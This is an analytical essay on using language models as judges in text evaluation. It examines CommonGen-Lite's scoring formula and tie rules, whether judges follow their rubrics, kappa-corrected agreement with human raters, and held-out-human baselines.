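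Much of the rest may come from the paraphrases being worse sentences. The prompt for writing them suggested using the passive voice, changing the tense, or replacing words other than the required ones with synonyms. "The dog catches the frisbee after I throw it" became "After the frisbee is thrown by me, it is caught by the dog". The paraphrase describes the same scene and keeps all four required words, but hardly anyone would say it that way. The official prompt favors natural use of the words and, for the same scene, the shorter sentence. GPT-4-turbo's sets got longer as the win-tie rate fell, and so did those of the other two models.

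This explanation doesn't fit perfectly either. If each paraphrase caused the same loss, one should have caused about half the loss of two, but the losses were 2.2 points for one and 15.1 or 20.2 for two. The average length didn't change with one paraphrase, so perhaps those paraphrases were less clumsy. A simple test would be to compare each paraphrase and its original separately against the same human reference. If the paraphrase did worse than its original, there would be less need to suppose that the judge favors variety.

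If clumsiness is the main cause, the result supports using GPT-4o as a judge, because it would mean that GPT-4o can tell a natural sentence from a clumsy one when both make sense. It would not show how well GPT-4o judges when neither sentence is clumsy.

Some of the verdicts in Ai2's results are hard to explain by appropriateness. For *car*, *drive*, *road* and *water*, the human reference was "A man drives the car slowly because there is water on the road". The judge preferred GPT-3.5's "I drive my car on the road next to the water" to this reference, but did not prefer Vicuna's "The car drives on the road by the water". Both models' sentences have full coverage and describe almost the same scene. The oddity of a car driving itself doesn't seem to explain the difference, because three other models also wrote "the car drives" and all three beat the human sentence.

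## Preferring one text to another on both criteria

The verdicts on wet roads and sewing machines come from CommonGen-Lite, which combines coverage and a judge's preference into a total score. Its code, Ai2's *CommonGen-Eval* (2024), dates from January 2024, and Ai2 last changed it that March, so the models on the leaderboard are long out of date. But Ai2 published the judge's full instructions, the formula for the total score and forty sample verdicts, so readers can trace a preference from the prompt to the total score.

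### The prompt and one verdict

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, received the required words, each labelled as a noun or a verb, and two sentences marked A and B. One was the candidate and the other a human reference. Ai2 told it to choose the sentence with the more natural and common scene, and added four rules:

1. The better sentence describes a common scene from daily life and uses all the words naturally.
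2. Prefer a sentence that uses every required word as the right part of speech.
3. If the two sentences describe the same scene, prefer the simpler and shorter one.
4. If they are equally good or equally bad, answer "tie".

The judge had to reply with A, B or tie and nothing else.

Ai2 did not rank these rules. Suppose one sentence is natural but lacks a word, and the other is complete but awkward. The second rule favors the complete sentence, while the main instruction mentions only naturalness and commonness. A judge could choose either sentence without clearly disobeying its instructions.

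One of the published word sets is *hat*, *knit*, *pile*, *rock* and *sit*. This is how the benchmark handled the sentence by Zephyr 7B, a small open chatbot:

1. Zephyr received the five words, a request for a short sentence about daily life, and two worked examples, one of them about a dog and a frisbee. It wrote about a woman who sits on a rock and "knits a hat from a pile of yarn".
2. A program found all five words, each as the right part of speech.
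3. GPT-4 Turbo compared the sentence with the reference, "The woman sat on a pile of rocks and knitted a hat".
4. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the reference, so Zephyr lost.

The rules give no obvious reason for this verdict. People knit with yarn, and they sit on a single rock more often than on a pile, so Zephyr's scene seems more common. The reference is three words shorter, but length should count only when the scenes are the same. Tulu 2 70B's loss on this set is easier to explain. Its sentence also has a woman on a pile of rocks with her knitting, but it adds peaceful scenery and is 20 words long, compared with 12 for the reference.

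All ten models lost on this set. Across the four published sets, the candidates won six of the 40 comparisons, and there were no ties.

### How the total works

These are selected rows from the leaderboard, in percent. GPT-4 Turbo appears in it as a contestant as well as being the judge.

| | Coverage | Part of speech | Win-tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, upper bound | 99.00 | 98.11 | 100.00 | 97.13 |
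| Human, lower bound | 99.00 | 98.11 | 50.00 | 48.57 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 97.44 | 91.78 | 50.44 | 45.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.33 | 90.11 | 50.78 | 44.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.11 | 83.00 | 49.78 | 38.06 |
| Yi-34B-chat | 80.11 | 75.11 | 39.44 | 23.73 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.11 | 73.33 | 17.89 | 11.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.56 | 76.44 | 15.44 | 10.45 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82.44 | 72.78 | 16.89 | 10.13 |
| Yi-6B-chat | 71.67 | 63.56 | 22.11 | 10.07 |

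USC INK Lab defines the total as the product of the other three columns. For two of the models:

- Llama 2 7B: 0.8856 × 0.7644 × 0.1544 = 10.45%
- Yi-34B-chat: 0.8011 × 0.7511 × 0.3944 = 23.73%

Llama includes all the words more often than Yi-34B, but its total is less than half as high because the judge preferred its sentences or called a tie much less often. The total is a product, so the win-tie rate influences it more than coverage does. From the lowest model to the highest, the win-tie rate more than triples, while coverage rises by about a third.

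The judge's verdicts have little effect on the ranking at the top of the table, where the win-tie rates of the two GPT-4 models and GPT-3.5 lie within one percentage point of each other. Every percentage in the first three columns is a multiple of 1/900, which suggests that the judge made one comparison for each of the benchmark's 900 human references. One percentage point would then be nine comparisons. GPT-3.5's total is about seven points below that of the June 2023 GPT-4, almost entirely because of the two columns that the program fills in.

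Those two columns overlap. A sentence can pass the part-of-speech test only if it contains every word, so a missing word lowers both percentages and counts twice in the total. If the judge follows the second rule, the sentence also loses the comparison, and the omission counts a third time. Suppose a model leaves out a word in 10% of its sentences, never uses a word as the wrong part of speech, and wins half the comparisons in which its sentence is complete. Its coverage is 90%, its part-of-speech score is 90% and its win-tie rate is 45%, so its total is 36%, even though 45% of its sentences are both complete and preferred.

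The double penalty may have changed the ranking. Yi-6B is last of the four models on the official total, but multiplying only the part-of-speech and win-tie columns, without coverage, puts it first with 14.1%, ahead of Mixtral (13.1%), Zephyr (12.3%) and Llama (11.8%).

There is a further difficulty, because a product of averages is not the share of sentences that pass every test. Consider two invented systems, P and Q, that each write ten sentences:

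| Sentences | All words present | Right parts of speech | P wins or ties | Q wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6–7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 9–10 | no | no | no | yes |

P and Q both have 80% coverage, a part-of-speech score of 70% and a win-tie rate of 50%, so both have a total of 28%. But five of P's sentences pass all three tests and only two of Q's do, so someone who needs usable sentences would much prefer P.

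The leaderboard's columns give only a range for the share of sentences that pass everything. The share can't exceed the smaller of the part-of-speech and win-tie percentages, and it must be at least their sum minus 100. The range is 14.6% to 39.4% for Yi-34B and 0% to 15.4% for Llama, so Yi-34B is almost certainly ahead on this measure too. It is 42.2% to 50.4% for the June 2023 GPT-4 and 32.8% to 49.8% for GPT-3.5, so either of those two could be ahead. Ai2's records list all three results for each sentence, so the exact share would have been easy to calculate.

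### What a tie is worth

GPT-4's win-tie rate of 50.44% means that it won or tied 50.44% of comparisons with the human reference and lost the other 49.56%. If more than 0.88% of the comparisons were ties, GPT-4 lost more often than it won. With 10% ties, for example, it would have won only 40.44%.

If two equally good systems tie on a share t of the items, each wins (1 − t)/2 of them and has a win-tie rate of (1 + t)/2. With ties on 20% of items, each wins 40% and has a win-tie rate of 60%. This is presumably why Ai2 describes the 50% win-tie rate in its human row as a *lower* bound. Human sentences would reach the upper bound of 100% if the judge compared each one with itself and always answered "tie".

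Other benchmarks count ties differently. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, gives each side half a win. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their scores on a set of tasks, counts a tie as a win for neither. The same verdicts then give quite different rates:

| A tie counts as | Two equal systems, 20% ties | A judge that always answers "tie" |
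|---|---|---|
| a win (CommonGen-Lite) | 60% each | 100% |
| half a win (*LaoBench*) | 50% each | 50% |
| no win (*Ground, Iterate, Trace*) | 40% each | 0% |

Only the half-win rule, which counts a tie as half a win, keeps the win rate of two evenly matched systems at 50% however many ties there are. The choice of rule hardly matters for *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, where four of 168 pairs of agents tied on one of the benchmarks, but it can matter a great deal when a language model is the judge.

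How often a judge declares a tie depends on what it has to produce. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave the same score to about two thirds of pairs when it graded answers one at a time, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared two answers directly. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics requests. The judge declared a tie on 18.5% of the prompts when it reasoned before its verdict, and on 43.5% when it gave only the verdict, as in CommonGen-Lite. Two equal systems would each have a win-tie rate of 59% at the first of these tie rates and 72% at the second.

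The increase has more than one possible cause. For the verdict-only version, Yorke also removed the instructions for the judge to write its own answer and to correct mistakes. And the judge saw each pair in both orders, so two opposite verdicts of equal strength also counted as a tie.

People and models may declare ties at different rates. In *Aya Model* (2024), an evaluation of the multilingual chatbot Aya, GPT-4 tended to pick a winner where people more often declared a tie. On the Hindi prompts, Aya's win rate against a version called Aya Safe was 25% according to people and 56% according to GPT-4. The difference in ties could explain part of that gap.

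A tie does not always mean that two systems are equally able. In three collections of user votes on chatbots, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties made up 30–40% of the contests and were more common for very easy and highly objective questions. Most competent models will write a good sentence for an easy set of words such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*. If half the sets in a test are easy, a weak model that ties with the reference on all of those, wins only 20% of the hard sets and loses the rest would have a win-tie rate of 60%.

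Unreadable replies from the judge can also become ties. *LaoBench* repeats the request once and records a tie if the second reply is also unreadable. This is harmless if each side gets half a win for a tie, but CommonGen-Lite's rule would credit the candidate whenever the judge failed to answer. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would avoid most of these problems, since readers could apply whichever rule they prefer.

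### Whether the verdict follows the criteria

Two sewing-machine sentences beat the human reference despite failing the program's check. One was GPT-4 Turbo's "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine by making a small pouch". Vicuna's "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine to make a dress" lost to the same reference.

The rules don't easily explain both verdicts. Both sentences break the second rule if "sewing machine" doesn't count as using the verb. If it does count, both are complete, and making a dress is at least as common as making a pouch. Vicuna's sentence is also one word shorter. The four sentences that passed the program's test all lost, including GPT-3.5's about a tailor who demonstrates "how to sew a straight line". The verdicts may have depended on the order of the sentences in the prompt, or on chance.

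A few odd verdicts are weak evidence about a judge's general behavior. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure how closely a large number of verdicts follow the stated criteria. They had each judge compare pairs of answers to Arena-Hard questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, consider how much each criterion mattered for the task, and then give an overall verdict. The judge made all six judgments on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

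The team then looked for the formula that best predicts a judge's overall verdict from its own five criterion scores:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

The b's are weights that the team estimated from the verdicts. R² measures how well the formula fits. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the squared differences between the verdicts and their average. Suppose four overall verdicts are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the formula predicts 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The average verdict is 3, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which means the criteria explain 90% of the variance in these verdicts.

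Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. They call the better of the two R² values *schematic adherence*. The table gives the share of variance left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
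| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The team concludes that many judges don't apply their rubric (the written list of criteria) as instructed. The DeepSeek figures are hard to explain if the judge bases its verdict on the five scores. However, some of the unexplained variance could come from judges that do follow instructions, because the prompt tells them to adjust the weights to the task, while each formula uses one set of weights for every question. If a judge gives most weight to correctness in a mathematics problem and to style in a poem, no single set of weights will fit its verdicts well.

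Missing scores may also have contributed. The team recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a score. Extraction failed for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in the first two settings, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's in the first setting.

A high R² doesn't prove that the judge followed its instructions either. In most settings, the rankings by different criteria were almost identical, with correlations often above 0.93. A judge might form a general impression of which answer is better and score that answer highly on every criterion. The five scores would then predict the overall verdict very well, even though the judge never weighed the criteria separately.

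Feuer and colleagues also compared the judges by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent results are across the questions in a test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

One result in the paper looks less alarming than the researchers suggest. After converting the verdicts to Arena-Hard's model rankings, they found that the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance with the simple formula and 100% with the flexible one, which they take as a sign that rankings hide the judges' incoherence. But each of their sets contains only ten or twelve models, and the flexible formula has 21 coefficients, so it would fit almost any ranking perfectly if the regression used one data point per model.

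*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests why an overall verdict may depart from the criteria even when a judge reads the texts well. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, with a separate request for each attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, yet all 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers found plan A more insightful.

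The judges seem to differ largely in how they weight the attributes they detect in a text. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A formula with fitted weights predicted about 82% of a judge's own overall choices. This figure can't be compared directly with Feuer and colleagues' percentages, because guessing which of two texts wins would be right about half the time. On some important attributes, the judges also disagreed about what the texts contained. When they chose different winners, their agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2%.

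Changing the written criteria may have only a modest effect. When Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's general criteria with ones that put accuracy first, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, but rerunning the original instructions changed it on 21.2%. Perhaps the more accurate answer was usually the more helpful one too, so a judge that followed the new criteria would reach mostly the same verdicts. On one programming problem, the judge gave a decisive win under the original criteria to a program that failed all three examples in the question, and under the accuracy criteria it chose the program that passed them. However, a later run with the original criteria also reversed the verdict.

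### Three ways to combine coverage with preference

One sentence for the frisbee words, "The dog catches the frisbee in the park", is natural but lacks *throw*. Another, "A frisbee is thrown by a girl and caught by a dog", uses all the words but is a little stiff. There are three common ways to choose between them.

With a single holistic verdict, as in CommonGen-Lite, the judge weighs the missing word against the stiff phrasing without a stated rule. This takes only one request and can handle cases nobody foresaw. But if the first sentence wins, the verdict doesn't show whether the judge missed the omission or gave it little weight.

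In the second design, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. The complete sentence would win on coverage and the other on naturalness, and a fixed rule would pick a winner from those results. In *SEAL* (2026), the judge votes for the left response, the right response or a tie on each principle and states its confidence, and a program derives the final verdict from the weighted votes. The judge can still give one principle more influence by stating more confidence in that vote, but the separate votes show which principles each response won on.

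Separate requests also seem to improve the individual judgments. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked judges whether a response met particular requirements and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on requirements the response met and on those it failed. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.17% when it checked one requirement per request and 70.44% when it checked the whole list at once. Pan and colleagues say the likely reason is that a judge working through a list can overlook an item or let one judgment interfere with another. The drawback is the number of requests, which would be 2,700 for three criteria on CommonGen-Lite's 900 comparisons.

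Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but left the ranking of models largely the same. Someone who only wants to know which model is best may therefore gain little from the extra requests.

The weights still have to be chosen, and they can be learned from examples of the desired verdicts. In Cao and colleagues' study, this raised the judges' average agreement with such verdicts from 66.48% to 71.97% without changing the judges. Naming the six most important attributes in the prompt worked less well for three of the four judges tested and about equally well for the fourth. If the balance between coverage and naturalness matters, setting it in the formula is probably safer than describing it in the judge's prompt.

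The third design requires coverage before it considers naturalness. A program first checks each sentence for the required words, and a sentence that lacks one loses to a complete sentence without going to the judge. The judge compares only complete sentences, so its instructions can focus on which is more natural. Of the two frisbee sentences, the stiff one wins automatically. The score is the share of sentences that pass the check and then win, so an omission counts only once. This design also saves money, since 224 of Yi-34B's 900 comparisons involved a sentence that had failed the part-of-speech test.

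*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a system that ranks products in an online shop, uses a version of this in which the judge itself lists the customer's hard constraints, checks both products against each one, and only then compares them on the remaining preferences. The judge can declare a tie if the evidence is insufficient. Having the judge check the constraints makes sense for a shopper's request, which a word search may not capture, whereas a program can check the CommonGen constraint with almost no computation.

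A pass mark also needs a rule for references that fail it, since 17 of the 900 sentences written by people (1.89%) failed the part-of-speech test. The natural rule is that a complete candidate beats an incomplete reference, and that the candidate isn't counted as a success when both sentences are incomplete.

Reporting only the win rate among complete sentences would be a mistake. Suppose one model completes 50 of 100 word sets, mostly easy ones, and wins 30 comparisons, while another completes all 100 and wins 50. The first has the higher win rate, 60% against 50%, but the judge preferred only 30 of its complete sentences, compared with 50 of the second model's.

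The main risk of a pass mark is that the check is wrong. On the sewing set, a pass mark would reduce the wins from two out of ten to none, because the two sentences the judge preferred both failed the check and the four that passed all lost. Anyone who thinks "sewing machine" should count as using *sew* will conclude that a labelling rule rejected two good sentences. Unlike a pass mark, a holistic verdict lets the judge overlook such an error.

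The pass mark therefore seems the best of the three options for strict requirements that a program can check reliably. It suits longer texts less well. Song and colleagues' two judges often disagreed about how much of a hockey match a summary covered, so a summary close to the pass mark could pass with one judge and fail with the other. For longer texts, a separate verdict on coverage with a moderate weight would do less damage when it was wrong.

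## Agreement with human judges

The usual reason for trusting a judge is that its verdicts match people's. The argument for letting it replace them goes roughly like this:

1. The aim of evaluating open-ended text is to find out which text people prefer.
2. The judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.
3. Therefore, the judge can stand in for people.

The best-known evidence that model judges often agree with people comes from Zheng and colleagues. Six chatbots answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. The team calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person, and how often two randomly chosen people agreed with each other.

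| | First question, no ties | First question, with ties | Follow-up, no ties | Follow-up, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. But excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, agreement was much lower, and GPT-4 lost its small lead on the follow-up questions.

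With ties excluded, agreement also rose with the difference between the chatbots' win rates, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very uneven ones. The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should probably expect agreement closer to 70% than to 85%.

### Agreement beyond chance

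Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding up the products gives pₑ. If both raters choose A half the time and B half the time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

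The same 85% agreement can be much less informative when one verdict is far more common than the other. In Ai2's 40 published CommonGen comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the human sentence 34 times, or 85% of the time. Someone who always chose the human sentence without reading either one would agree with 85% of those verdicts. Chance agreement would also be 1 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85, so kappa would be 0.

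Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They report that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

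Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, however. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to a chance agreement of about one third, which is the correct figure if A, B and tie are equally common. But 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

The two figures probably differ because they cover different comparisons. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. About 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 would then come from including ties, and the other 17 from correcting for chance.

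Results from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better and has no ties, fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement with these labels was 95.6%. If the two labels were balanced, correcting for chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90.

The judges must therefore have done badly on the MT-Bench ties. If a third of the human labels were ties, the judges matched only about 26% of them, because that rate combined with 85% agreement on the other two thirds gives 65% overall. This fits the evaluation of the Aya chatbot, in which GPT-4 often picked a winner where people declared a tie.

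Kappa also lowers the figure for agreement between people. If the labels are balanced, the first-question results without ties become 0.70 for GPT-4 and a person, and 0.62 for two people. With ties, they become 0.49 and about 0.45. A kappa of 0.48 is therefore no reason to think that the judge agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

### The held-out-human baseline

Zheng and colleagues pointed out a reason why the human figure may be too low. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people. More generally, if a share p of people prefers A, and p is at least one half, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A judge that always picks the majority answer agrees with a random person with probability p, which is at least as high.

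A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other, yet make mistakes that no person would make. If people are unanimous on half the questions and split 60 to 40 on the rest, two people will agree on 100% of the first half and 52% of the second, or 76% overall. A judge that always sides with the majority on the split questions will agree with a given person on 60% of them, so it could get 8% of the unanimous questions wrong and still reach 76%.

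The comparison favors the model judge more when researchers measure its agreement with a *pooled label*, such as the median of several people's scores, but measure human agreement between individuals. The median is easier to match than one person's score because it reduces the effect of individual quirks and mistakes.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters by giving people the same kind of target. Their *held-out-human baseline* works like this:

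1. Set aside one person's scores.
2. For each text, take the median of the other people's scores.
3. Pair the first person's scores with those medians.
4. Do the same for every other person, and calculate the agreement across all the pairs.

Suppose four people rate how natural a sentence about a frisbee is and give it 3, 4, 4 and 5, while the judge gives it 4. The judge matches the median human score, but only one of the six pairs of people has matching scores. If each person is instead compared with the median of the other three, which is always 4, two of the four match, so the human agreement rate rises from one in six to one in two.

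He and colleagues applied this to existing ratings of code summaries, which describe what a piece of code does, and commit messages, which describe a change to a program. Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries, and six had rated each of 400 messages. The judges were the models that had done best in the original studies, GPT-4-turbo for the summaries and GPT-4 for the messages. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

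| Text and criterion | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest | Judge with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
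| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge did worse than people even with the easier target. The exception was rating how well a commit message explains the reason for a change. GPT-4 appears to beat people there, 0.75 to 0.69, but scores slightly lower than they do on the fairer comparison, 0.75 to 0.78. The same reversal occurred in a third task, rating code readability, although the judge's deficit there was small enough to be due to chance.

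Model judges can look especially good on texts that people disagree about. For half of the commit messages, the six scores for "why" differed by at least two points. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. The held-out baseline was 0.57, and the difference between 0.57 and 0.63 could be due to chance.

When all three people scored a code summary's content differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the human alpha was close to zero, even with the held-out baseline. But the researchers selected these summaries because the three people disagreed, without using the judge's scores, so low human agreement was almost guaranteed.

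He and colleagues therefore replaced the model judge with a person and selected the summaries on which the other two people disagreed. This person also seemed to beat the human baseline, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. Its apparent advantage on disputed summaries is thus no evidence that it judges them better than a person would.

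Newer models did not clearly improve on these results. For "what changed", Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.54, 0.47 and 0.45, compared with a human baseline of 0.65. For "why", they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below both the human baseline and GPT-4's score. He et al. reused the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, so prompts designed for the newer models might have raised their scores.

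These were scores for individual software texts, so they don't overturn the 2023 result for pairs of chatbot answers. MT-Bench has something close to a held-out baseline. On the first question, without ties, individual people matched the majority vote 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%. The 90% is too high because the majority included each person's own vote. The proper baseline is probably between 81% and 90%, so GPT-4 could be slightly better or worse than a typical person.

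### Replacing one person

Whether a model can replace a human judge seems to depend mostly on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a test that leaves out each person in turn and compares how closely that person's ratings and the model's match those of the others. The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical when hundreds of people each rate only a few items.

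*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with several human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and measures the change in agreement. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04 in those repetitions.

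The team tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best of five prompting methods for each model. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because the best method was chosen after seeing the results. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so it is practical to run before relying on a judge.

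Passing the test supports replacing one person in a group of raters, but not the whole group. If one of three people has an odd preference, the other two can outvote that person. Three copies of the same model would probably share their odd preferences, and their close agreement would make the problem harder to notice.

### Whether human preference is the right target

Even perfect agreement with human judges would show only that the model reproduces their verdicts. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that those verdicts may be poor measurements, because researchers often give raters vague instructions or define the same criterion in different ways.

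Many researchers check model judges against SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored the fluency of each summary's individual sentences from 1 to 5. One later team had a judge score each summary separately from 1 to 3, using the team's own definition of fluency. Another team asked its judge which of two summaries was "more fluent relative to the passage" and didn't define fluency. Agreement is hard to interpret when the people and the judge answered different questions. Clearer instructions and matching questions would solve much of this problem, so it is more a criticism of particular datasets than of human judgment in general.

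Better instructions won't remove every disagreement, because sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their vote in only 34%, so in roughly 41% of cases they kept their own verdict while accepting that the other was reasonable.

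In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how to check a judge when rating criteria have several valid interpretations. An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguishes a *forced choice*, where the rater selects one option, from a *response set*, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

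Forced choices can make people and a model judge appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose they all think that either of two frisbee sentences, A and B, could reasonably win. Forced to choose, people pick A 80% of the time and the judge picks B 80% of the time. Their verdicts match in only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, although their response sets (the answers they consider acceptable) would be identical. Choices can also match when people and the judge differ about which answers are acceptable.

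A tie option solves this only if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both choices are reasonable. MT-Bench's instructions told raters to use the tie button sparingly, so some of their votes for A or B may reflect very weak preferences.

The method used to check judges can affect which one a developer chooses. In an earlier draft of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The model chosen by the usual checks performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

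Disagreement among human raters is sometimes worth preserving. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where people may disagree for reasons that matter to the evaluation. Model judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing people with models could hide those differences. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test overall while failing to represent a smaller group of raters, and they suggest testing each group separately.

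Preference is also different from correctness. Someone who compares two hockey summaries without seeing the match data will probably prefer the one that reads better, even if it gives the wrong score. A model judge that learned to copy this preference would agree with human judges but still reward the error.

Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences (0.47 and 0.49), but very different kappas on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct (0.28 and 0.88). Someone choosing between the two judges by their MT-Bench results would have had little reason to choose Claude Opus 4.6, even though it was far better at recognizing correct answers.

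Human preference is a poor target for facts that raters cannot check, but a better one for the naturalness of a CommonGen sentence, because naturalness depends on how people speak.

### Ranking systems on average

Defenders of model judges can reply that a judge doesn't have to be right about every pair, as long as it ranks systems correctly on average. The 2023 study provides some support for this, since the chatbots' win rates according to GPT-4 closely followed their win rates according to people. Some individual errors cancel out in an average, as with the coverage scores for hockey summaries.

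But how well they cancel depends on their direction, which an agreement rate doesn't show. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 55 of 100 comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them in 15:

| The judge's 15 errors | X's wins according to the judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 favor X, 7 favor Y | 56 | 85% |
| All 15 favor Y | 40 | 85% |

The judge's result is almost the same as people's in the first case, but it reverses their ranking in the second. Errors could all favor Y if, for example, the judge rates Y's style more highly than people do.

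Random errors don't reverse the expected ranking, but they do make the systems look more alike. If the judge reverses people's preference at random in a share e of comparisons, a true win rate of w appears as:

w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

With an error rate of e = 30%, roughly that for closely matched chatbots in the 2023 study, a true win rate of 55% appears as 52%. At a 95% confidence level, the margin of error is five points with about 380 comparisons and two points with about 2,400. CommonGen-Lite's 900 comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split, but not a 52% win rate.

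Averaging a judge's verdicts is enough to rank systems when people's preferences are the right target, the judge's errors don't favor one system, and there are enough comparisons to detect the difference between the systems. A small bias may not change the ranking if that difference is large. These conditions are easiest to meet when comparing a weak chatbot with a strong one, and hardest when comparing two good systems that write differently.

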